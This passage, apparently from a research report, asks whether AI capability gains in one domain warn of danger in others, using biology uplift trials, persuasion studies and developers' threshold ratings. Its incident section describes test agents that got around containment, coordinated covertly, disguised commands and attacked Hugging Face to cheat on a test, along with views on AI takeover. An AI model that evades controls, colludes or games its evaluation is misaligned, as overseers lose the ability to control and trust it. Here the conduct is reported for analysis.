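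Hong, Kleinman and colleagues offer several reasons for the gap. Experts write the benchmark questions in technical language, and a novice may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong. In the trial, models often recommended the wrong materials for one of the harder tasks. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because some laboratory skills are easier to copy from a video than to follow in text. Between the second week and the last, people with AI came to think it less helpful, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

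AISI's own laboratory studies, which it has described only briefly, sound more worrying. It reports that novices with an AI model can succeed at hard laboratory tasks, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. But participants chose how much to use it, so the most motivated participants may have both used the model more and worked harder. In the 2025 trial, heavier use did not predict success at growing cells, the only task with enough successes to check.

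The 2025 result doesn't show the limit of what AI can do now. The models are more than a year old, and the researchers warn against using the trial to estimate the worst case. A trial with novice undergraduates also can't measure how much AI helps people who already have the skills. Musheno describes work from August 2026 in which experts used specialised models to design viruses that infect bacteria, built nearly 300 of them and recovered 16 that worked.

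### AI against professional persuaders

Persuasion requires no laboratory work, and trials of AI persuasion show large effects. AI had no clear advantage over ordinary campaigning in early 2025. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) found no significant difference between a chatbot and human campaign advertisements. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested newer models in August and November 2025. On whether illegal immigrants should qualify for cheaper college tuition, the models tested in August moved support by 20 percentage points, while a campaign video moved it by 13.5.

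Part of that advantage comes from the format. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) found that two OpenAI models were 41% and 52% more persuasive in conversation than in a 200-word message. To separate skill from format, researchers need human persuaders who also hold conversations.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, did this with 4,055 people, who rated their agreement with a UK policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation. The researchers gave the human persuaders a generous chance by paying cash prizes of up to £1,000, letting the debaters choose the topics, and running a four-round tournament among 1,154 online workers to find the most persuasive. The table shows each group's effect in percentage points, compared with a chat about a neutral topic.

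| Human persuaders | Their effect | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after practising against the AI | 9.7 | 4.1 |

None of the 275 people in the first two studies was measurably more persuasive than the AI systems. In another experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased the average gift by about 7 pence, and Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21 pence.

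The AI's advantage came largely from speed. Debaters wrote about 54 words per message and took 95 seconds over each, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers limited the AI to human message length and speed, it lost its lead over the coached debaters. Under these limits, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from 37. The number of claims predicted persuasion well, whether or not the claims were true.

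### One conversation or eight weeks

People in these trials had agreed to spend about a quarter of an hour on a political argument. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion in a setting closer to daily life. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up, an ordinary chatbot, or an ordinary chatbot followed by a single openly persuasive conversation.

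Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while the one open conversation moved it by 21. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users into a debate. A shift of 1 point could still decide a close election if one chatbot reached most of the voters. The covert chatbot had fewer chances to argue, and nothing in the result suggests that it argued less well. A test of persuasive skill would miss the difference in opportunity.

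Hiding its intent may also make a chatbot less persuasive. In a shopping experiment by Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, chatbots steered people toward sponsored products, which they would have picked 20% of the time by chance. A chatbot instructed to hide its intent got 41% of people to choose one. More than half did so when the chatbot persuaded openly, even if they had been warned first.

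The effects also fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect and the effect on donations were no longer detectable.

People's impressions of an AI adviser also don't reliably predict what they do. Cheung (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, had participants discuss a donation with a chatbot, with another person or with nobody. Participants rated the chatbot as more convincing than the human adviser, but donations did not differ across the three conditions. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, found sizeable effects on behaviour, but the later Hackenburg study cites that paper as evidence that a model's effect on attitudes may not predict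 its effect on actions.

### Whether a graded effect can sound an alarm

Persuasion is a matter of degree, whereas a model either breaks into a network or doesn't, so someone has to decide how much persuasion is dangerous. AI systems crossed the obvious thresholds at different times. They had roughly matched ordinary people by 2025, according to a review of seven studies that Tadepalli (2026) cites in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*. They surpassed campaign advertisements in August 2025 and expert persuaders in trials that ran from October 2025 to May 2026. Karnofsky suggested using a model that clearly beats professionals as the threshold, and AI systems have already met it, at least in text conversations with strangers.

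A fixed number of points would be a worse threshold, because the size of the effect depends on the question. PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions* describes an experiment in which a six-minute conversation moved American voters' support for a presidential candidate by nearly four points out of 100. The British trials moved opinions on policy by about 13. The same model could therefore exceed a ten-point threshold in the British trials but not in the American experiment.

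Instructions matter nearly as much. In the November 2025 experiment by Chen, Kalla and Le, GPT-5 moved opinion by 20 points when simply told to persuade, the largest effect of any model and prompt. Telling the models to rely on information cut GPT-5's effect to 11 points but made Claude Sonnet 4.5 more persuasive. A tester who used only the information prompt would have ranked GPT-5 last.

Safeguards can hide a model's abilities. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked several leading models to argue for conspiracy theories. Most could increase people's belief in the theories, but GPT-5.2 almost entirely refused. Its result therefore measures its safeguards rather than its ability to persuade, and an attacker who got past the safeguards might have a very persuasive model.

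A usable alarm would probably need a fixed set of questions, several prompts, a version of the model that doesn't refuse, and the same group of human persuaders each time. Testers would watch for changes in the gap between how persuasive the model and the humans are. They would still miss small changes. With about 1,000 conversations for each group of humans, Hackenburg and colleagues could measure the AI's lead only to within about 1.5 points either way.

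### Whether coding scores predicted any of this

None of these researchers set out to test whether coding or cyber scores predict uplift or persuasion, so the evidence is indirect. In biology, it points against a close link. In AISI's software tests, models went from under 5% success on hour-long tasks in late 2023 to over 40% in mid-2025. Yet models from that summer didn't measurably help novices finish the core laboratory tasks. Models had already outscored experts on written biology tests more than a year earlier, when they could do very little hour-long software work. Coding gains therefore came too late to warn of the written results and were at best a premature warning about laboratory work.

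One trial can't show whether uplift rises along with coding scores, though. Researchers would need to repeat it with several generations of models. That would take a lot of participants' time, since the 2025 trial alone took more than 22,000 hours.

There is more to compare in persuasion. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most persuasive model overall in the November experiment, and its developer also presented it as the best model for coding. But with only four models, the best coder would also rank first in persuasion one time in four by chance. Grok 4 is a partial counterexample. It was the least persuasive of the four, although its developer, xAI, reported in July 2025 that it scored about twice as high as OpenAI's o3 on Humanity's Last Exam, a hard test of expert knowledge.

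Chen, Kalla and Le nonetheless conclude that recent gains in general capability have made models much more persuasive. Both of their experiments included Grok 4, so the other models can be compared with it. On the minimum wage, Claude's effect was 1.25 times Grok's in August and 1.56 times in November, when Sonnet 4.5 had replaced Sonnet 4. OpenAI's went from 0.92 times Grok's to 1.36 times when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.1. These increases are only weak evidence for their conclusion, because neither is more than two standard errors and the models argued both sides of the question in November but only one in August.

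The British results suggest why the link might be weak. If persuasion depends mainly on how many claims a model can present to someone in a few minutes, then writing speed explains much of it, and better reasoning might add little. Models could write quickly long before they could hack or run experiments. Tadepalli points out that persuasion is one of the few hard-to-check skills for which researchers can compare test results with what happens outside the laboratory.

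### Results that arrive late

Trials with people measure something much closer to the harm than benchmarks do, but their results take months to appear. The laboratory trial began on 26 June 2025 with models already on sale, and its results appeared on 18 February 2026, nearly eight months later. The British persuasion study included Claude Opus 4.1, which was available in August 2025, but the paper did not appear until June 2026. News of Mythos Preview's jump in hacking came two months before that paper, so anyone relying on the published trial as a warning would have heard about hacking first, even if persuasion had crossed its threshold earlier.

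In the warning-time model, if general ability doubles every four months, an eight-month delay cuts the mean warning from 12 months to four and raises the chance of having no usable notice from 7% to about 31%. If ability doubles every two months, that chance is about 69%, and the warning usually comes after the danger has arrived.

Some of the delay is avoidable. A persuasion platform can stay open between studies, and each conversation takes minutes, so a developer could run the same trial on every new model before release and have results within weeks. That would make persuasion a fairly quick indicator, although a doubtful guide to the other domains. Biology is harder to speed up because cells take time to grow and novices take time to learn. Testers could gain some time by counting how many steps people complete, since the AI group in the 2025 trial was ahead on nearly all of them but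 showed no clear advantage in completion rate. Developers also don't have to wait for a trial before acting. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices.

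## Developers' threshold ratings: which domain crossed first

When a developer adds safeguards because it can't rule out a danger, it usually explains the decision in a system card, the safety document it publishes with a new model. These cards are the closest available record of which domain crossed a threshold first, and when. They need careful reading because each company writes its own thresholds, runs most of the tests and interprets the results.

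### OpenAI's ratings

OpenAI's series of ratings is the easiest to follow. Under its original framework, from December 2023, it rated each model Low, Medium, High or Critical in four categories: cyber, persuasion, autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons (CBRN). It could release a model only if the rating was Medium or lower with safeguards in place.

Persuasion ratings rose first. In August 2024, OpenAI rated GPT-4o "borderline medium" on persuasion and Low on CBRN, autonomy and cyber (*GPT‑4o System Card*, 2024). A month later, it rated o1-preview Medium on both persuasion and CBRN (*o1 System Card*). By early 2025, o3-mini was also rated Medium on autonomy, and only cyber was still at Low (*o3-mini System Card*).

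In April 2025, OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework. It removed persuasion, replaced autonomy with AI self-improvement, and dropped the Low and Medium levels, which it said had played no practical part in the work. The *o3 and o4-mini System Card* reports that these models, the first under the new rules, were below High in all three categories.

| Date | Model | Persuasion | Biology and chemistry | Cyber | Autonomy, later AI research |
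|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | GPT-4o | Borderline Medium | Low | Low | Low |
| September 2024 | o1-preview | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Early 2025 | o3-mini | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| April 2025 | o3 and o4-mini | Not rated | Below High | Below High | Below High |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | Not rated | High, as a precaution | Below High | Below High |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | Not rated | High, as a precaution | High, as a precaution | Below High |
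| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Not rated | High, as a precaution | Critical | Below High |

The first High rating, in biology and chemistry, appears in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), dated 17 July. Cyber followed almost seven months later with GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI described as its first launch at High in cyber. *OpenAI's new model leaps ahead in coding capabilities* (Goldman, 2026) dates that launch to 5 February 2026. In March, OpenAI extended the same cyber safeguards to a general-purpose model, according to its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026).

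Cyber reached Critical about seven months later. On 7 August 2026, after a few days of internal tests, OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out Critical capability in Astra. It confirmed the rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). Two days later, in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI kept biology at High and rated AI self-improvement below High.

On these ratings, cyber would have failed as a bellwether for biology. It was at Low when CBRN reached Medium and below High when biology reached High, so it would have missed both crossings. Biology reached High before cyber, so it would have worked once as a bellwether for cyber, but cyber then reached Critical while biology stayed at High.

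The warnings that proved correct came from within the domain that later crossed. In June 2025, OpenAI announced that its models were approaching High in biology, and it applied the rating a month later. In late 2025, it rated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max below High in cyber but expected models to cross "in the near future." It also rated the next coding model, GPT-5.2-Codex, below High, and the one after that crossed.

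### Anthropic and Google

Anthropic's first crossing was also in weapons. In May 2025, it released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), which has stricter security measures and limits on help with CBRN weapons. Anthropic later explained that better test results meant it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with a basic scientific background develop such weapons. Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist, said "we at least feel it's close enough that we can't rule it out," according to TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*. Anthropic also acted early so that it could develop and test the protections before it needed them, according to its *Activating ASL-3 Protections*, so the date reflects the company's preparations as well as the model's ability.

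In 2026, Anthropic rated its models against two levels of chemical and biological weapons capability. A model with CB-1 capabilities could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. A model with CB-2 capabilities could functionally replace rare expert talent, which Anthropic considers the limiting factor in developing new weapons. These levels resemble OpenAI's High and Critical, and Anthropic's results match OpenAI's. Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5 as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities, and reached the same conclusion about Claude Mythos 5.1, "with some uncertainty." Opus 5 was also below Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research and was not close to substituting for the company's research staff.

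Anthropic gives no comparable date for cyber, because its 2025 policy set formal thresholds for weapons and AI research but not for hacking. Its release decisions are a rough substitute. In April 2026, it limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations. It then released its next major model as Fable 5, for general use with safeguards that block high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity, and as Mythos 5, for a few trusted partners with the relevant safeguards lifted. By this measure, Anthropic considered cyber capabilities dangerous enough to restrict about a year after weapons capabilities.

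Google's alerts came in the opposite order, with cyber before CBRN. In its documentation for Gemini 2.5 Pro, from the first half of 2025, Google reported that the model had reached the alert threshold for cyber. In August 2025, it reported a CBRN alert in the model card for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. Neither model had reached one of Google's critical capability levels, and an alert is a lower bar than OpenAI's High, so the two companies' dates aren't directly comparable. Still, the difference suggests that which domain crosses first depends partly on who sets the thresholds.

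Researchers may also have fewer dated crossings with which to test a bellwether. *Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP)*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's policy, describes the 2026 version as putting less emphasis on whether a model passes a threshold and more on an overall assessment of risk. That may be a better way to judge a model, but it would produce fewer dates.

### Why the order reversed

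High and Critical mean different things in different domains. In biology, a model can reach High by giving novices good enough advice. In cyber, it has to do the work itself, by automating either whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws. High therefore looks harder to reach in cyber, but Critical seems harder to reach in biology. To reach Critical, a hacking model has to do the same kind of work against tougher targets, while a biology model has to move from advising novices to either helping experts create something new or working without people.

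The order and timing of the crossings could result entirely from thresholds set at different levels of ability. Suppose one general ability drives both domains and rises by one point a month, starting from 0 in July 2025. If biology's High threshold is 0 points, cyber's High is 7, cyber's Critical is 13 and biology's Critical is 20, then biology crosses High first and cyber crosses Critical first, on roughly the dates in the table, although neither domain leads the other. The order of crossings alone therefore can't show that biology was ahead in 2025 or that cyber has since overtaken it.

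Precaution also affects the dates. When OpenAI rated ChatGPT agent, it had good evidence that the model was below High in cyber. No model could complete a simulated attack on a small online retailer's network, even with hints, unless testers supplied part of the solution code. Its biology tests were less decisive. Seven experts spent three to five hours each with the agent and put its success rate at about 7.7 on a ten-point scale. They also thought inexperienced users would still need practical laboratory skills, and that the model's mistakes could set a semi-experienced person back by months. OpenAI rated the model High in biology because several small improvements together might have put it over the threshold.

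How early a developer says that it "cannot rule out" a danger depends on how well its tests can rule the danger out. In cyber, a model's failure to attack a simple network is reassuring evidence, and developers lose that evidence only once a model is quite capable. In biology, written tests stopped providing reassurance while there was still little laboratory evidence. Biology may have reached High first partly because it is harder to test, whereas a bellwether should move early because models have become more capable in that domain.

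More than a year later, the biology rating is still precautionary. OpenAI ran four tests of laboratory knowledge on Astra. Each had an indicative threshold, a score set in advance as a sign that a model may have reached High.

| Test | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct | Indicative threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 56% | 63% | 31% |
| Troubleshooting published protocols | 41% | 45% | 54% |
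| Hands-on knowledge seldom written down | 63% | 90% | 80% |
| Troubleshooting unpublished protocols | 48% | 63% | 36% |

Astra exceeded three of the four thresholds, but one of those results depends on counting refusals as correct answers, which OpenAI does to get an upper bound on the model's knowledge. OpenAI also suspects that the last two tests in the table have become saturated, and says further laboratory trials could still change the High rating.

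OpenAI confirmed its precautionary Critical rating in cyber after 25 days. Its experts had Astra attack a widely used browser and the core of an operating system, and they weren't allowed to give it ideas or steer its research. Astra broke into the browser after 29 hours. The experts then found that the browser version they had tested lacked some of the public release's protections, and Astra adapted its attack to the public release in another 12 hours. It compromised the operating system within 12 hours.

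Even a demonstration like this leaves room for judgement, because OpenAI's threshold refers to "many" hardened systems and its experts tested only a few. Irregular, a security company that also tested Astra, saw it break into browsers, phones and cloud databases but recorded no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Still, a successful attack on a current browser is much stronger evidence than a high score on a written test.

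### Testing effort and real differences

Judging by the number of tests, the reversal doesn't seem to result from OpenAI looking harder for danger in cyber than in biology. For Astra, OpenAI used six automated cyber benchmarks and eight current biology tests, and it brought in outside evaluators for both domains. The domains differ more in what testers can safely try. In biology, testers are limited to harmless substitutes, such as predicting the results of experiments that other scientists have already done.

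OpenAI handled weak tests differently at the two levels. At High, it treated uncertainty in biology as a reason to assume that models had crossed. At Critical, it concluded from low scores on substitute tests that Astra had not crossed. It set the indicative thresholds for the new Critical tests partly by surveying 14 outside experts, and says they were difficult to set. A Critical rating also disrupts development far more than a High one. OpenAI's 2025 framework called for a halt to further development until the company had specified adequate safeguards, and OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened protections. Developers therefore have less reason to assume that a model has crossed Critical when the evidence is uncertain.

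Anthropic's judgement about CB-2 has a similar weakness. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, an outside assessment of the evidence on Mythos 5.1, notes that this judgement depends heavily on labour-intensive tests. To the reviewers' knowledge, Anthropic's newest automated test for CB-2 dated from May 2026. Labour-intensive tests are hard to repeat for every release, so a crossing in biology could go unnoticed for longer than one in cyber.

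There is also evidence that cyber did pull ahead. After Mythos Preview's jump in hacking in April, nobody had matching biology scores to show whether the jump was general. OpenAI's card for Astra comes closer, because it compares Astra with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol in both domains. Irregular found that Astra solved 86 of 226 hard hacking challenges, against 34 for Sol. The table below shows results from three of the four tests OpenAI uses to look for Critical ability in biology. Each test has its own scale, and each Astra figure is the better result from two versions of the model.

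| What the model predicts | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Indicative threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| How efficiently variants of a gene-therapy virus assemble | 0.529 | 0.528 | 0.600 |
| How small changes to a human protein affect its function | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| How well bat coronaviruses enter cells of different mammals | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.75 |

Astra also fell well short of the threshold on the remaining test, which involves predicting how a virus that infects bacteria will evolve. Between these two models, cyber ability jumped while the biology ability that OpenAI considers most dangerous changed little. That is a problem for cyber as a bellwether, although two models from one developer can't show what happens over a longer period. Biology might still follow after a delay, and the substitutes might be poor measures of the ability that matters.

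SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, found a more mixed pattern. Astra scored about the same as Sol or lower on two difficult tests of biological knowledge, but it set a record on a virology test. Its clearest gain was in computer-based work. When rebuilding biological AI models from published papers, it reached 83% of the published performance, compared with 69% for Sol. This task needs a lot of coding, so coding skill may carry over to computational biology sooner than to the knowledge that laboratory work requires.

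Astra was below OpenAI's High threshold in AI research even though it had reached Critical in cyber. OpenAI rates a model High in this domain if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. One of the tests, which OpenAI calls a "bellwether", asks a model to find bugs that took OpenAI's researchers hours or days to fix. OpenAI expects debugging to improve early because it often means searching through a lot of information without building anything new. Astra scored 78%, a meaningful improvement on Sol but below the indicative threshold. If cyber is a leading indicator of AI research, a High rating in AI research should follow, but the ratings so far show only that it hadn't happened when cyber reached Critical.

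### Which domains OpenAI tracks

This record covers only domains that developers rate. Since April 2025, OpenAI has closely tracked a capability only if the risk meets five criteria. The last column of the table is an interpretation of how they apply to persuasion, since OpenAI said only that persuasion risks didn't fit them and pointed to its definition of severe harm.

| Criterion | What OpenAI requires | How persuasion compares |
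|---|---|---|
| Plausible | An identifiable route from the capability to severe harm | A route to a manipulated election is easy to describe, but one to mass deaths is harder |
| Measurable | Tests that closely track the potential for harm | Trials measure changes in opinion well, but not whether they change votes months later |
| Severe | Death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Political damage is hard to express in deaths or dollars |
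| Net new | An outcome that wasn't possible at the same scale or cost with the tools of 2021 | Propaganda is old, but cheap personal conversations with millions of people are new |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Harm that people feel at once, or can't feasibly repair | Opinions usually shift slowly, but an election is hard to reverse |

OpenAI argued that many of the problems of AI persuasion need society-wide solutions. It would deal with the rest by banning the use of its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and by investigating misuse. An outside safety researcher, speaking anonymously in Goldman and Kahn (2025), *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, defended this approach, saying that persuasion is hard to evaluate before release and is a vaguer danger than help with a cyberattack or a chemical weapon.

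Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, called the downgrade "a mistake given the increasing persuasive power of LLMs." Courtney Radsch, a senior fellow at Brookings, said it ignored groups for whom persuasion may be especially dangerous, such as children and people in authoritarian states. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried more generally about companies giving a risk lower priority just as their systems approached it. Recent models had already risen to Medium on persuasion, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025), which gave her concern some support. Under the old rules, a High rating that remained after safeguards would have blocked a release.

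Requiring a risk to be measurable could also let risks that are easy to measure displace more important ones. A company builds tests and safeguards for the domains on its list, so those domains get recorded dates for crossing thresholds and then appear to be where danger emerges first. Persuasion's rating rose before any other category's in 2024, and OpenAI removed persuasion from its list eight months later. In trials that ended in May 2026, AI systems out-persuaded professionals in text conversations. Persuasion might have reached High before cyber did, but OpenAI was no longer rating it.

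There is still a good reason to require that thresholds be measurable. Without a reliable test, nobody outside the company can check whether a model has crossed a threshold, and the company can decide the answer to suit itself. Even with many tests, such uncertainty can last a long time, as it has in biology. But difficulty of measurement can't fully explain OpenAI's decision on persuasion. OpenAI keeps a separate list of research categories, partly for dangers it can't yet measure rigorously, and it put long-range autonomy and nuclear weapons there but not persuasion. Google, by contrast, added a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025.

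OpenAI took up persuasion again on 28 May 2026, this time as harmful manipulation, in a framework published to meet new legal requirements in California and the European Union (OpenAI, 2026). The framework also covers cyber, CBRN and loss of control, and it defines severe harm much more broadly, to include a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. OpenAI sets tiers of rising capability for the other three categories but not for manipulation, where it calls its approach "exploratory". It expects monitoring after release to work better than tests beforehand, so evidence of a dangerous rise in persuasion would probably have to come from how people use its models.

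## Incidents and use: where effects appeared first

OpenAI's reliance on monitoring after release assumes that dangerous abilities leave traces in the world. Criminals, security teams and AI researchers have used capable models long enough to leave such a record, but it is much fuller in some domains than in others.

### Where people have documented harm

The best-documented harms come from ordinary crime, though data on how common or severe they are remain limited. Bengio and colleagues write that people use AI systems for scams, fraud, blackmail and sexual images made without consent. Evidence of AI use in real cyberattacks has also grown, including one reported espionage campaign in 2025. Irregular's *From AI-assisted to AI-orchestrated* describes the model as the primary operator in that campaign. In biology, the main development Bengio and colleagues list is that companies added safeguards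 as a precaution.

Fraud and fake sexual images fall outside the five risk domains. They need little capability, and many people have a motive, so they spread long before models could do anything an expert would find difficult. Harm can therefore appear first where models are easy and profitable to use, rather than where they are most advanced.

Of the five domains, cyber has the clearest record. The second edition of the Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) reports that misuse incidents have "grown precipitously", particularly cyberattacks and sexual abuse material. For biology and chemistry, it cites benchmark scores above those of PhD-level experts and safeguards that users can consistently get around.

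### Counting software flaws

The most precise public measure of AI's effect on cybersecurity is Epoch AI's count of serious software flaws at 21 organisations that used Claude Mythos Preview. The count was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. Epoch expected further growth because organisations take time to record a flaw after finding it. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues put the rise at more than 1,000% for some critical software.

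The rival explanation is that the organisations searched more, with funding from both Anthropic and OpenAI. If the 21 organisations searched about 3.6 times as hard in May as in 2025 and found flaws at the same rate per hour, the count would have risen by 262% with no improvement in the models. Epoch also cites a claim by the startup AISLE that even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic used to advertise Mythos Preview.

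The organisations' own accounts suggest that the models' ability mattered too. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, said that frontier models did the equivalent of a year's penetration testing in under three weeks. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, rated Mythos Preview as good as elite human researchers, though the model found no new kinds of flaw. Epoch concludes that Mythos Preview's advantage was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and better judged which flaws were serious. Separating the effect of ability from that of spending would require running an older model on the same code with the same budget.

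The count also measures the work of defenders, who found these flaws in order to fix them. It shows that AI cyber capabilities had a large practical effect within weeks, but it doesn't show a matching rise in attacks.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI had given the agents a very hard hacking test, with fewer safeguards than its public products have, to measure their full ability. It meant to keep them off the internet and apart from one another. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to an internal research model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. The model's agents got around the controls, exchanged messages and attacked outside systems to try to cheat on the test.

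METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI control, sent investigators to OpenAI. One of them reports in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026) that about 1,200 agents communicated with one another and about 700 took part in the attack. The agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. According to OpenAI, 93% of the test problems they discussed came from a set of 198 that none of its models had ever solved. Many agents already had the answers but thought the scoring program would check how they got them. OpenAI's version of the program did not check this, so attacking Hugging Face gained them nothing.

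| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves the first message for other agents |
| Late May | Agents reach the internet, and an OpenAI team notices some of the activity |
| 4–8 July | Agent traffic causes an outage; OpenAI rebuilds the affected service, which erases the messages, and resumes testing |
| 10–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an intrusion |
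| 19–20 July | A security alert prompts OpenAI to investigate, and it connects its agents to the intrusion |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role |

OpenAI's alert came 68 days after the first message and three days after the victim went public. Jackson and Ford (2026) stress in *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* that OpenAI had missed several chances to spot the activity since late May.

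### Cyber ability as a sign of lost control

In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) pointed to AISI's finding that models such as GPT-5.6 Sol could sustain long attacks, and wrote that the incident "implies these theoretical capabilities do apply in real-world settings." This supports using cyber tests to measure cyber ability. The incident also came before the formal rating. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reports that safety experts took it as a sign that OpenAI's models had reached the Critical threshold in cyber. On 7 August, about four weeks after the intrusion began, OpenAI first said that it couldn't rule out Critical, and it was referring to a different model, Astra.

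It is harder to say whether cyber scores warned of a loss of control. Hacking scores jumped in April, three months before agents escaped a test in July, but the two events weren't in separate domains. The agents were taking a hacking test with reduced safeguards, and they used hacking to cheat on it. Agents being tested on another skill might have been just as inclined to cheat but lacked the means.

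The scores also came from AISI's tests of a single agent on a simulated network, whereas hundreds of agents pooled their work against Hugging Face. OpenAI thinks that pooling took the agents well beyond what any one of them could have done, so a tester who relied on single-agent scores would have underestimated the group.

OpenAI later reviewed a training run that contributed to the model and found that complex cheating and unauthorised messages between agents had both become more frequent as training went on. Either trend would have been a more direct signal of the eventual harm than a hacking score. OpenAI found these trends with monitors it had improved using what it learned from the incident, so it might not have recognised them in June.

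In the CSIS primer, Musheno calls the incident "an early full-stack example" of dangerous capability and loss of control combining. Cyber ability determined how much damage the agents could do. Their willingness to ignore limits is a separate property that a cyber benchmark doesn't measure.

### Two readings of the incident

Cotra reads the incident mainly as a failure of alignment. Six months earlier, the typical publicly known case of cheating involved one agent that altered a test or opened an answer file. In this incident, more than a thousand agents worked together on long projects, and some risked failing their own tasks to help the group. About 7% of the transcripts that investigators examined contained a command disguised as a different one. Compared with the earlier cases, Cotra writes, the attack seems "more than 50%" of the way to a complete takeover by AI, by which she means one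 that begins inside the AI company. She expects frontier agents to be able to set up a lasting covert presence in a company within about six months. These are her personal judgements, and "more than 50%" is her impression of severity, not a measurement.

In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) treat the OpenAI incident as primarily a security failure. They argue that OpenAI hadn't taken adequate precautions and that known methods of controlling agents would have prevented the attack. They think better agents will need better controls, and they expect extra spending on control to help more than extra spending on alignment. They also doubt that rogue agents pose an open-ended danger. In their view, cyberattacks have unusual properties that let agents carry them out alone, so society should defend against that risk specifically and address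 biological and military risks separately.

Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers expect better security alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents improve. Kapoor and Narayanan admit they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions and underestimated how fast AI capabilities could grow in a domain such as cyber.

For choosing a bellwether, the most important disagreement is over whether dangerous behaviour will be visible before it causes serious harm. Kapoor and Narayanan see support for their view that AI dangers develop gradually, because the bad behaviour became public while the agents were still poor at hiding it and far from causing serious harm. Cotra replies, in effect, that the agents were trying to fool a scoring program, not people, and that agents with a different target might leave no such trail. If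 Kapoor and Narayanan are right, incidents will keep arriving in time to be useful, though cyber incidents will mostly warn of more cyber incidents. If Cotra is right, this may be the clearest warning anyone gets. The evidence of disguised commands seems to favour Cotra on the narrower question of visibility, since the agents were already learning to conceal their actions, though from a scoring program rather than from people.

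*OpenAI's rogue agents are a normal accident*, from the Foundation for American Innovation, compares the attack to the Morris worm, a student's experiment that infected about a tenth of the machines on the internet in 1988 and prompted institutions to prepare for deliberate attacks. On that view, people should almost welcome such incidents, but this makes sense only while the incidents remain this mild.

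### AI research inside the companies

AI research differs from the other domains because its main effect, faster progress, takes place inside the companies that would have to report it. Anthropic has published the most about this. Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, reports the company's estimate that Claude led 26% of this work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic obtained the estimate by having its own models rate the work, and people still supervised what Claude led. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic presents the estimate alongside measures of how well people oversee AI agents and how the company divides its computing power, and promises access for outside evaluators.

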